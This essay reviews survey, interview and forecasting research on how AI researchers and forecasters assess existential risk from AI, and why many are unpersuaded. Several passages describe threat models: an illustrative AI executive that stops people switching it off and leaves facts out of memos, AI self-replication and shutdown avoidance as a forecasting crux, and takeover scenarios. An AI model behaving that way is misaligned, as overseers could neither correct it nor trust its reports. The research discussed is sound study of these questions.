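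There is some evidence that researchers distinguish how soon a risk might arrive from how large it is. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports how AI safety and ethics researchers rated four scenarios. They placed human extinction among the higher risks but not the more imminent ones, and the erosion of people's skills among the more imminent risks but not the higher ones. The scenarios were written to differ in their level of risk, so the ratings mainly confirm that participants could see the difference. They don't show that anyone would have thought of extinction without a prompt.

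Another possible explanation is that Hanna's 10 was a polite way to write "small chance, don't know", and she leaves extinction out of her worries because she never really believed the number. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right, because neither team asked the same people for both a probability and a chief worry. But if we assume that the two samples reflect the same population, we can estimate how common people like Hanna are. About half of researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more, and 3.4 percent named it as their chief worry, so at least nine in ten of those who gave such a probability would have named some other worry. Even with the generous count of 12 percent, more than three quarters would have.

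### Which number people quote

People who want the public to take the danger seriously quote the probabilities. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin did so in their 2023 talk. SmartMania reports warnings from current and former employees of AI laboratories, then gives ESPAI's latest mean and median as the view of a broader sample. The subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Someone who sees only these numbers would not guess that the same respondents were much more concerned about deepfakes than about misaligned AI.

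People who think the danger gets too much attention quote the 3 percent figure. Karanam answers the question in her article's title with "Our survey suggests not", but respondents were asked only whether something else concerned them more than existential risk, not whether existential risk concerned them. She adds that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment, but people who repeat the figure tend to leave that out. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part in ESPAI, argued for other priorities without citing any such figure. He told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction was a "smokescreen" for more urgent issues. A researcher could agree with him about urgency and still give extinction a 10 percent chance.

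Both sides also leave out what the researchers said about policy. Campaigners for a slowdown can correctly say that half of the researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, but as many researchers favoured going faster as going slower. The 3 percent figure doesn't support opposition to safety spending either, since 72 percent of ESPAI's respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

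## How well researchers know the arguments, and why many never took them up

Researchers who put a 10 percent chance on extinction but name some other worry may not know the arguments. Field tested this more directly than the larger surveys had by asking people in machine learning how well they knew eight technical terms, four of them from AI safety.

He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where he was doing the work. About a tenth replied. Of the 111 participants, roughly two thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry, and 87 reached the final third of the survey.

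| Term | What it means | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | a simple way to predict a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Markov random fields | a statistical model of variables that affect their neighbours | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | choosing the model with the least error on the training data | 43% |
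| AI alignment problem | getting AI systems to pursue what people want | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | different goals leading to the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | having AI do what humanity would want if it were wiser | 77% |

Only 21 percent knew instrumental convergence "well" or "a fair amount", a low figure for an idea on which the standard argument depends. But 43 percent also didn't know empirical risk minimization, which most people who train neural networks do routinely, so someone can evidently understand an idea without knowing the textbook term for it.

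The same may be true of instrumental convergence. In a later question, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge on their own in sufficiently advanced AI, although only 37 percent knew even a little about the term. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 percent of them accepted something close to the conclusion without knowing the term.

That later question was one of nine statements that participants rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Field based them on objections that a language model had extracted from 42 interviews by another researcher, Vael Gates. The most widely supported statement was that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 78 percent agreed (77 in his table). But 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. The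 two views are compatible, just as a structural engineer may think newspapers exaggerate the danger of collapsing bridges and still think that engineers should be concerned about it. The 78 percent figure reflects respondents' views about professional duty and is only weak evidence of how large they think the danger is.

### Two outlooks and one weak correlation

Field found that people who thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals were also more likely to think that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI and that catastrophic risks are overstated. He calls this the "AI as controllable tool" perspective. People with the opposite perspective, "AI as uncontrollable agent", tend to expect AIs to have self-preservation drives and to believe that researchers should be concerned.

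He concludes that experts cluster into these two viewpoints, but the analysis grouped statements, not people. The same statements would correlate even if researchers were spread evenly from least to most worried. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, most respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome, which makes two separate camps seem unlikely.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. Among participants who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Those who knew instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. That means familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers, though Field's conclusion describes the link between unfamiliarity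 and low concern as strong. With 111 participants, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.4.

Even this weak correlation may come mostly from a handful of safety researchers. Their average scores on the nine statements are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them answered. On the statement that risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 out of 5, and everyone else averaged about 3.3. If they also averaged 3.5 on a familiarity scale from 0 to 4 and everyone else averaged 1.2, roughly as the percentages in the table suggest, including them would produce a correlation of about −0.19 even if familiarity made no difference among the other participants. Field reports the correlation only for the whole sample, and recalculating it without the safety researchers would be an easy and valuable check.

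Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who find the danger plausible have a reason to read about it and so come across the vocabulary. The short texts that Field had participants read during the survey had no clear effect on their views. ESPAI's much larger samples don't support the ignorance theory either, since respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median probability as everyone else.

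### Ninety-seven conversations

Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, used a slower method that avoids some of these problems. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and explained the arguments to them before asking what they thought. According to the project's page, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes paid Zoom calls of 40 to 60 minutes, which Gates arranged through cold emails that didn't mention AI safety. Few people accepted, and Gates thought this had probably made the sample friendlier than the field.

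Gates put two arguments to the interviewees. The first was that highly intelligent systems will not optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. To explain them, Gates described an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting anyone. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off if they keep interrupting its plans that way. Even if people must approve a one-page memo before it acts, it can leave out whatever might make them refuse.

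| What interviewees said at some point in the conversation | Number |
|---|---|
| Humanity will build AGI | 73 of 97 |
| Humanity won't build AGI | 30 of 97 |
| The argument about wrong objectives is valid | 55 of 95 |
| The argument about wrong objectives is invalid | 58 of 95 |
| The argument about avoiding shutdown is valid | 55 of 91 |
| The argument about avoiding shutdown is invalid | 51 of 91 |
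| Misuse of AI is a bigger problem | 17 |
| Other large-scale risks are more dangerous | 11 |
| Safety depends on what type of AGI people build | 7 |

The counts for each argument add up to more than the number of people who answered, because many interviewees took both positions. At least 18 called the argument about wrong objectives valid at one point and invalid at another. A survey would have recorded one answer from each of them, and that answer might have depended on when they gave it.

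People who rejected the argument about wrong objectives often said that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of development, or that companies would test systems before releasing them. Others said that humans have alignment problems too, that nobody would write such an objective, or that alignment need not be perfect. The most common objections to the argument about shutdown were that designers would avoid objectives with this effect and that people or other AI systems would provide oversight.

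These counts are rough. One person, who had not done the interviews, assigned most of the category labels, and nobody systematically checked them. Gates also skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed uninterested or frustrated.

But the interviews are the best available test of the idea that researchers are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. Among the interviewees, 76 percent had heard of AI safety but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who accepted the argument about wrong objectives, 30 had never heard of alignment. Just over half of the people new to the term accepted the argument, compared with just under two thirds of those who already knew the term. In a sample this small, that gap could be due to chance. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) concluded from several such comparisons that people who had heard of safety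 or alignment were "weakly but fairly robustly" more sympathetic.

Unfamiliarity can explain why researchers had not discussed the arguments, but it doesn't explain well why some of them disagree. About a third of those who already knew of alignment didn't accept the argument about wrong objectives, while many who had never heard of alignment accepted the argument within the hour.

Awareness has probably risen since then. In Field's survey, 70 percent of academics knew at least a little about the alignment problem, a stricter test than having heard of it. The samples differ, but ChatGPT came out between the two studies and very likely made some difference.

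Researchers can also accept an argument without working on the problem. Of the 55 interviewees who gave some answer about whether they would do alignment research, three already did and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or an incentive. Those who said no mostly had other priorities and skills, felt that the problem wasn't theirs to solve or that they weren't close enough to the frontier, or wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first. Gates suspected that many thought they were being asked whether they were free to add an alignment project to their existing research.

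Hanna, who studies tumours in medical scans, would probably have heard the argument that way. Her grant funds tumour research, her students joined her laboratory to do that research, and nobody has told her what alignment research on medical scans would look like. She could accept every premise of the argument and still not change her work. When Gates followed up five to six months later, 12 of the 82 people who replied said that the interview had led them to do something new at work, and none of the 13 who had expressed interest were among them.

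### Failed predictions

Specialization can explain why any one researcher works on something else, but not why, for decades, so few people in a field of many thousands specialized in existential risk from AI. Several writers have looked for the reason in the field's history, customs and incentives.

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who works on AI safety, is among those who point to the field's history of hype to explain why many researchers never took up the arguments. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Funders lost patience with such promises in the mid-1970s and again around 1990, periods researchers call AI winters. Those who stayed in the field learned to talk about narrow, measurable problems and to be suspicious of anyone who talked about human-level machines. The argument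 for existential risk begins with human-level machines, so it sounded like the earlier promises that had embarrassed the field.

If this explanation is right, sceptics should object mainly to the first premise, and some do. In Field's survey, 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and one participant compared an assigned text with the books of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for extrapolating trends in computing power. Gates's interviewees were more likely to reject the two arguments if they thought AGI would never arrive. But three quarters of the interviewees expected AGI at some point, and many of them still rejected at least one argument.

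Gates found little relationship between researchers' age and whether they rejected the arguments, and those who did were if anything slightly younger. This is only weak evidence against the idea that memories of the last AI winter make researchers more dismissive. The median interviewee was about 30, too young to remember it, and supervisors who do remember can pass their caution on to their students.

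The clearest example of this caution comes from the field's leaders. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) reports that in 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a panel to consider the possible loss of human control over intelligent machines. The panel was "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", and doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control. Caution about hype may have made its members hard to persuade, but they had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion before giving this view.

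After so many failed predictions, researchers had good reason to distrust new ones about when human-level AI would arrive. But those failures are much weaker evidence about what would happen if it did.

### Argument without experiments

A second explanation is that machine-learning researchers distrust untested conclusions. Field borrows a distinction from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. In the engineering approach, researchers start from the faults of existing systems and ask which could get worse. In the philosophical approach, they reason about extremely advanced systems, sometimes using thought experiments about behavior that no current system is capable of. The classic texts on existential risk take the philosophical approach, but training and conferences in machine learning reward the engineering approach.

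Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 poll of safety researchers, has made a similar point about science in general. He describes normal science as a collection of customs and protocols in which a good argument is not by itself a reason to act. A researcher who changed direction because of an argument, without data, would be behaving oddly by her profession's standards even if the argument was sound.

This predicts that researchers will be more receptive if they have seen something like the problem in their own work. Gates's results fit reasonably well. Researchers in reinforcement learning train systems by trial and error using a reward, and they regularly see those systems exploit loopholes in it. About 30 percent of the interviewees in that area rejected the argument about wrong objectives, compared with 57 percent of those in computer vision, where a typical system labels pictures and gains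 nothing from exploiting loopholes. Each group had only about 20 people, and Gates calls the comparisons between subfields "chaotic", so the difference may not be real.

Of 16 interviewees in mathematics or theory, 56 percent rejected the argument about wrong objectives. Their own work is abstract, so a dislike of abstraction can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps they wanted a proof as much as the engineers wanted an experiment, and the texts offered neither.

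The growth of the safety literature also fits this explanation, since the topics that grew most, such as interpretability, produce measurements that a conference reviewer can check. Of the explanations based on professional habit, this one has the most evidence, but it is also the hardest to separate from a substantive objection. A researcher who asks for an example may be following the customs of her field, but she may also be right that an untested chain of reasoning about unprecedented machines deserves little confidence.

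### Reputation

Bensinger puts more weight on fear of embarrassment. In his account, a researcher who becomes worried about AGI usually keeps it to herself, because the subject sounds like science fiction and her colleagues may hear her concern as an attack on their field. The next person who becomes worried then sees nobody else who seems concerned, and says nothing either. As a result, the arguments spread slowly, even if each person who hears them finds them plausible. He also thinks the field is under pressure both to play up AI, so that the work seems important, and to play it down, so that the researchers seem serious. He sees vague talk about curing cancer some day as a way to do both.

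If he is right, people should express more concern in private than in public, and the anonymous surveys do show more concern than the field's public tone would suggest. But the same gap would appear if researchers were like Hanna. Bensinger's account also implies that researchers underestimate how worried their colleagues are, which is a more distinctive prediction.

Gates collected a little evidence on this by asking interviewees what they would change about their colleagues' attitudes. Of the 41 who answered, 18 wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety. When that many people think their colleagues care too little, some of them are probably wrong about those colleagues. But the category covered every kind of ethics and safety concern, including problems such as biased hiring software. A better test would be to ask researchers to guess the median answer to ESPAI's general question,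 then compare their guesses with the real median. If worries about reputation are keeping people quiet, the guesses should be too low.

### Careers and money

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written on AI safety for many years, offers a harsher explanation. He lists several kinds of sceptic, including people who haven't read the literature, people who have met only weak versions of the argument, and AI researchers whose expertise lies elsewhere. He compares the last group to an expert on cement who gives advice on where to put the emergency exits. He also says many AI researchers have an obvious conflict of interest, because their salaries, stock options and prestige depend on AI development continuing without interruption. This gives them reasons not to believe that AI development could require regulation or a moratorium. He draws parallels with tobacco companies that denied the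 harm of smoking and oil companies that denied climate change.

He offers no data on whether these interests shape anyone's opinion. Elsewhere in the paper, to show how powerful he finds the argument from deliberately malicious AI, he mentions that some senior researchers, worried that a paper on the subject might affect the development and funding of AI research, contacted the people who wrote it. This suggests that a few people thought about money, but it isn't evidence that money shaped their view of the risk.

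The simplest version of the explanation predicts that people in industry will be more dismissive than academics, and that the most successful researchers, who have most to lose, will be the most dismissive of all. The data mostly point the other way:

- Gates found no big difference in sympathy for the arguments between academia and industry. In ESPAI's 2022 round, which Gates also examined, industry researchers were the more worried.
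- Interviewees who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it. Those who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). This was one of a great many correlations in the analysis, with no correction for the number tried.
- In Field's survey, industry participants agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, with averages of 3.57 and 3.27. They agreed less that safety work slows progress and wastes time, with averages of 1.86 and 2.29. Probably only 14 of them answered.

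Only the first half of the last item supports Yampolskiy. The comparisons make it unlikely that financial interest is the main difference between sceptics and the rest. They can't rule out self-interest, since academics also depend on the reputation of AI, and a professor at a famous university may simply have more colleagues who talk about alignment.

Bensinger, who is very worried about AI, also thinks salaries explain only a small part of the silence. Machine-learning researchers could discuss AGI far more than they do without coming close to having to resign, and many could easily find other work. Researchers were also even quieter about existential risk before the 2010s than they are now, though there was little money to be made from neural networks then.

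### The movement behind the arguments

The last explanation is that researchers distrust the people who brought them the arguments. Donors linked to effective altruism, such as Open Philanthropy, paid for much of the early work. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that a few rich donors have used this money to draw attention and talent away from harms AI is already causing. Researchers who share this view, or who have only noticed that the people warning about extinction have their own forums and vocabulary, can feel that taking the argument seriously means joining that group.

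If this explanation is right, hostility should be greatest among people who know the movement well, and it should weaken once researchers with no ties to the movement make the same case. The AI ethics and AI safety literatures are nearly separate, which is consistent with the first prediction. The second is plausible because so many new safety papers now come from people without a verified link to the older organizations.

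There is little direct evidence on whether suspicion of effective altruism keeps researchers from taking up the arguments. None of Field's nine statements is about the movement or its funding. His participants weren't hostile to safety research in general, since only 17 percent agreed that it often slows progress and wastes time. Effective altruism got its name only around 2011, so suspicion of it can't explain why AI researchers ignored I. J. Good's article in the 1970s. Such suspicion probably matters a lot to some critics in AI ethics and very little to someone like Hanna, who may never have heard of the movement.

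### Motives on both sides

None of these explanations, even if true, would show that the sceptics are mistaken. Tobacco companies had a financial motive to deny that smoking causes cancer, but the much higher cancer rate among smokers showed they were wrong. They would have had the same motive if smoking did not cause cancer.

Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, and elsewhere describes that consensus as belonging to the AI safety community. But most members of that community already thought the risk was serious when they joined, so their agreement doesn't support their view as strongly as climate scientists' agreement supports theirs. People don't usually become climate scientists because they have already concluded that the planet is warming. Yampolskiy does accept that "skepticism" is a fairer word than "denial" for doubts about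 future superintelligent systems, because the evidence there is weaker.

Sceptics explain other people's worry in the same way. Yampolskiy has collected some of their phrases, including "crypto-religious", "technopanic" and "opportunism". The career argument can also be reversed, because a safety researcher's salary depends on AI being dangerous, and a company that calls its product a possible threat to civilization is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Field did his survey on a fellowship that also hosted most of the safety researchers in his sample, and people in that position might like to hear that sceptics just haven't read the arguments. That could explain why he called a weak correlation (−0.23) strong, but it doesn't change the correlation itself.

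Motives matter more when we have to take someone's word. If Hanna tells a journalist that talk of extinction is nonsense and gives no reason, it is fair to ask whether she has read any of the arguments and what she would lose by believing them. But if she says that an AI trained to find tumours has no goals that could lead it to seek power, she is denying a particular premise, and we can check it without knowing anything about her grant.

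## What happens when experts are taken through the arguments

If low concern came only from not having read the arguments, explaining them to sceptics should raise their estimates of the risk. Gates's interviews tested this briefly, and many machine-learning researchers accepted an argument within an hour of hearing it. According to *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 51 percent said five to six months later that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That effect was not necessarily a higher estimate of the risk, though, and an hour is short for a case that fills several books. Other projects have given people months, or asked for their estimates before and after.

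### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. The experts came from several fields, and the questions covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. Over four stages, participants first forecast alone and later argued in teams that mixed superforecasters and experts.

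The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize, so on distant questions the organisers scored how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. The participants who believed most strongly in AI risk overestimated how much risk the others would forecast.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the final medians for AI:

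| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts gave extinction from AI about eight times the probability that the superforecasters did. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for other causes of extinction, such as nuclear weapons, but the difference was much larger for AI. Part of the gap may therefore have nothing to do with the arguments about AI. Studying a danger may lead people to rate it higher, or those who already think it likely may choose to study it.

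After four months, neither group had persuaded the other of much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but still disagreed about the risk of extinction.

Critics said that the tournament hadn't really tested the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the case for AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion "in the middle of a dozen other questions" was too little even for a smart person. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though the organisers say that their experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. McCluskey also admitted that he had been a poor advocate. After so long on LessWrong, he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought AI was hype, and he was not prepared to argue with them.

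### Two months on one question

Both complaints appeared in July 2023. The institute had run a smaller, more intensive project in April and May that partly addresses them. It used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had given good reasons. The other eleven, who were concerned about AI, were safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The institute began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

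The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, on why this could be the most important century in history. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

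| Probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest answer | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest answer | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who raised an estimate only to correct a typing error. After two weeks' work on the best available version of the case, the sceptics as a group had not shifted overall.

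The concerned group moved more, as six of the eleven lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Only one cited something like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

The question was narrower than ESPAI's. It counted only extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, fewer than a million people survive or the world economy stays below a trillion dollars. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines would not count. One concerned participant lowered an estimate after coming to think an AI takeover was more likely to leave survivors. The sceptics' 0.12 percent therefore isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's median of 5 or 10 percent. But the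 definition doesn't explain the disagreement between the two groups, because when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the median was 1 percent among the sceptics and 32 percent among the concerned participants.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups did not disagree because they had misunderstood each other. At the end, both groups wrote down the best arguments on each side, and their lists mostly matched. The report calls this "moderate evidence" in its summary and "strong evidence" in its conclusion. Moderate seems right, because the organisers judged the match themselves, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them. (Rosenberg and colleagues later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).)

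The study shows that careful forecasters can learn the arguments well and stay unpersuaded. It is weaker evidence about machine-learning researchers, because the organisers chose the sceptics for their scepticism, and most of them were generalists with no special knowledge of AI. Nobody has paid a random sample of people like Hanna to spend 80 hours on the subject.

### Looking for a crux

The organisers also wanted to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds about the larger dispute. They and the participants thought of about 250 candidates, nearly all to be settled by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how high they would consider the risk if it happened.

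The best crux was whether METR (an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The report illustrates the effect of this crux with two pseudonymous participants, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

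| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap between the two to 30.3 points, and a no would narrow it to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues combined Blake's and Yael's odds into a single probability of 22 percent for a yes. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. (The report gives 21.5, apparently from unrounded figures.) The best question they could find would therefore remove, on average, only about 5 percent of the disagreement.

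Even that 5 percent depends on giving some weight to Blake's view of the crux. If we use Yael's own 31.5 percent instead, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. A consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to lower her estimate on average, because she would already have lowered it.

The same logic limits how far the sceptics could expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it at 1 percent, since 10 percent of 1 percent is 0.1 percent. How they would respond to surprising evidence is more informative. If testers found the three abilities, the median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1 percent chance.

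One of the quick questions may already have an answer. Participants forecast whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it showed "power-seeking behavior", which included autonomous hacking. The hacking by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 arguably met that condition, so the answer depends on whether stopping those agents counts as disabling the system. In 2023 the median sceptic put the risk at 0.20 percent if the answer was yes and 0.12 percent if it was no. The median concerned participant put it at 30 and 18 percent. By these forecasts, a yes would leave the two groups further apart, although many people would expect such an event to settle the argument.

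Each group cared most about what its own kind of expert would think. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates. The concerned group's median estimate was 6 percent if they did and 32 percent if they didn't, while the sceptics' median was 0.1 percent either way. Superforecasters mattered more to the sceptics, whose median would rise to 1 percent if superforecasters became more worried. Participants seem to have assumed that if people whose judgement they trust had changed their minds, there must be good new evidence, so they probably weren't planning simply to copy their peers. They did not make the same assumption about people on the other side.

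These conditional forecasts are unstable. One question, about two incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people, appeared in both a ten-minute and a one-hour version. In the short version, the concerned group's median risk was 37 percent if the incidents happened. In the long version it was 17 percent, lower than their estimate without any incidents, perhaps because some of them thought the incidents would make governments act. Individual answers to the long version ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

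### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. The sceptics therefore weren't assuming that powerful AI is impossible or centuries away. They also gave a 30 percent chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad, compared with 40 percent for the concerned group.

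The disagreement is largely about speed. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long period in which AI is very capable but people remain in charge and can correct mistakes. Some argued that running the world takes robots and physical infrastructure as well as intelligence, and that many less common tasks would still need people.

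"Sceptic" is a slightly misleading name for this group. Several members objected to it, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone can finish 80 hours of argument with a very low estimate of the risk and still want governments to do a great deal about AI.

### What machine-learning researchers like to read

Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 researchers, picked at random from those who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021, to read several short introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each one, including how much they liked it and agreed with it. Gates reported in December 2022 that they preferred pieces aimed at a machine-learning audience, which were more technical, less philosophical and mostly written by machine-learning researchers.

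The forum discussion of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* showed that essays by Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, which argue most directly that AI could permanently disempower humanity, did badly with machine-learning researchers. They responded well to a series by Jacob Steinhardt, who starts from how real systems change as they grow. One commenter hoped somebody would write a text that both persuades machine-learning researchers and states the most serious concerns.

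The researchers may have disliked the philosophical style, in which case a technical version of the same argument would do better. They may instead have disliked the conclusion and preferred the popular texts because those claimed less. Gates and Burns tested existing texts, in which style and conclusion varied together, so the ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. The natural next text to test is *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which Richard Ngo and colleagues wrote for this audience and which keeps the alarming conclusion. In the LessWrong discussion of the study, one of the two who ran it expressed particular interest in this paper but thought the revised version had come out too late to include.

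The study was a small pilot that measured approval rather than persuasion. A researcher can enjoy an essay without changing her estimate of the risk, or be irritated by one and still come away more worried.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a public event at Harvard. He talked for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35. Kestin raised objections, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after.

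*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean probability people gave for extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their answers, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them. The effect depended strongly on how much people said they already knew.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change, in percentage points |
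|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is roughly what we would expect if an argument has most of its effect the first time someone hears it. Unlike newcomers, people who had already read the book had nothing new to learn. Two people account for the drop among the experts, so it could easily be chance.

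The table is also relevant to Field's suggestion that unfamiliarity explains low concern. In this audience, people who knew little about the arguments arrived just as worried as people who knew a lot, and by the end they were, if anything, more worried. But the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so it included few of the unfamiliar and unconcerned people Field had in mind. Only 8 of the 89 were academics or academic researchers (not counting students).

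Other features of the event make the rise hard to interpret. Soares was the speaker and one of the two people who wrote up the results. The survey asked people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which makes a high answer easier to give. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also want to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Nobody asked them again a month later, so it is unclear whether the change lasted.

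Comparing the results with the adversarial collaboration suggests that the audience matters more than the time spent. Worried newcomers moved by 12 points after an hour, while doubtful forecasters hardly moved after 80 hours. Even in relative terms, the sceptics' median rose by only a fifth, and almost as many of them lowered their estimates as raised them. It is much easier to show that an argument persuades people who came to hear it than to show that it would persuade the field.

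### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 tournament questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on them overall. If one group had done much better, we might trust its forecasts for 2100 a little more.

The experts did better on at least one prominent question about AI. The tournament asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. The experts said 2030 and the superforecasters said 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so the experts' forecast was five years too late and the superforecasters' was ten. This should worry the sceptics somewhat, because their low estimates of the risk this century depend on events taking a long time. But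 a forecaster who was wrong about how soon machines would do hard mathematics could still be right that they won't kill anyone.

The 38 questions also covered subjects such as renewable energy and biological weapons, and a good record on those is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI. The superforecasters' earlier record is also short-range. In one large project that compared them with other people, the average question was open for 214 days. Most of the cruxes from the adversarial collaboration will be resolved in 2030, and they will be a better test because the two groups disagreed about many of them. For example, the concerned group's median probability for progress in lethal technologies was 40 percent, and the sceptics' was 20 percent.

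### Burden of proof and trust in theory

The sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration started from different views of what needs explaining. One concerned participant, called Teshi in the report, described the sceptics' approach as "default-success" and the concerned group's as "default-failure".

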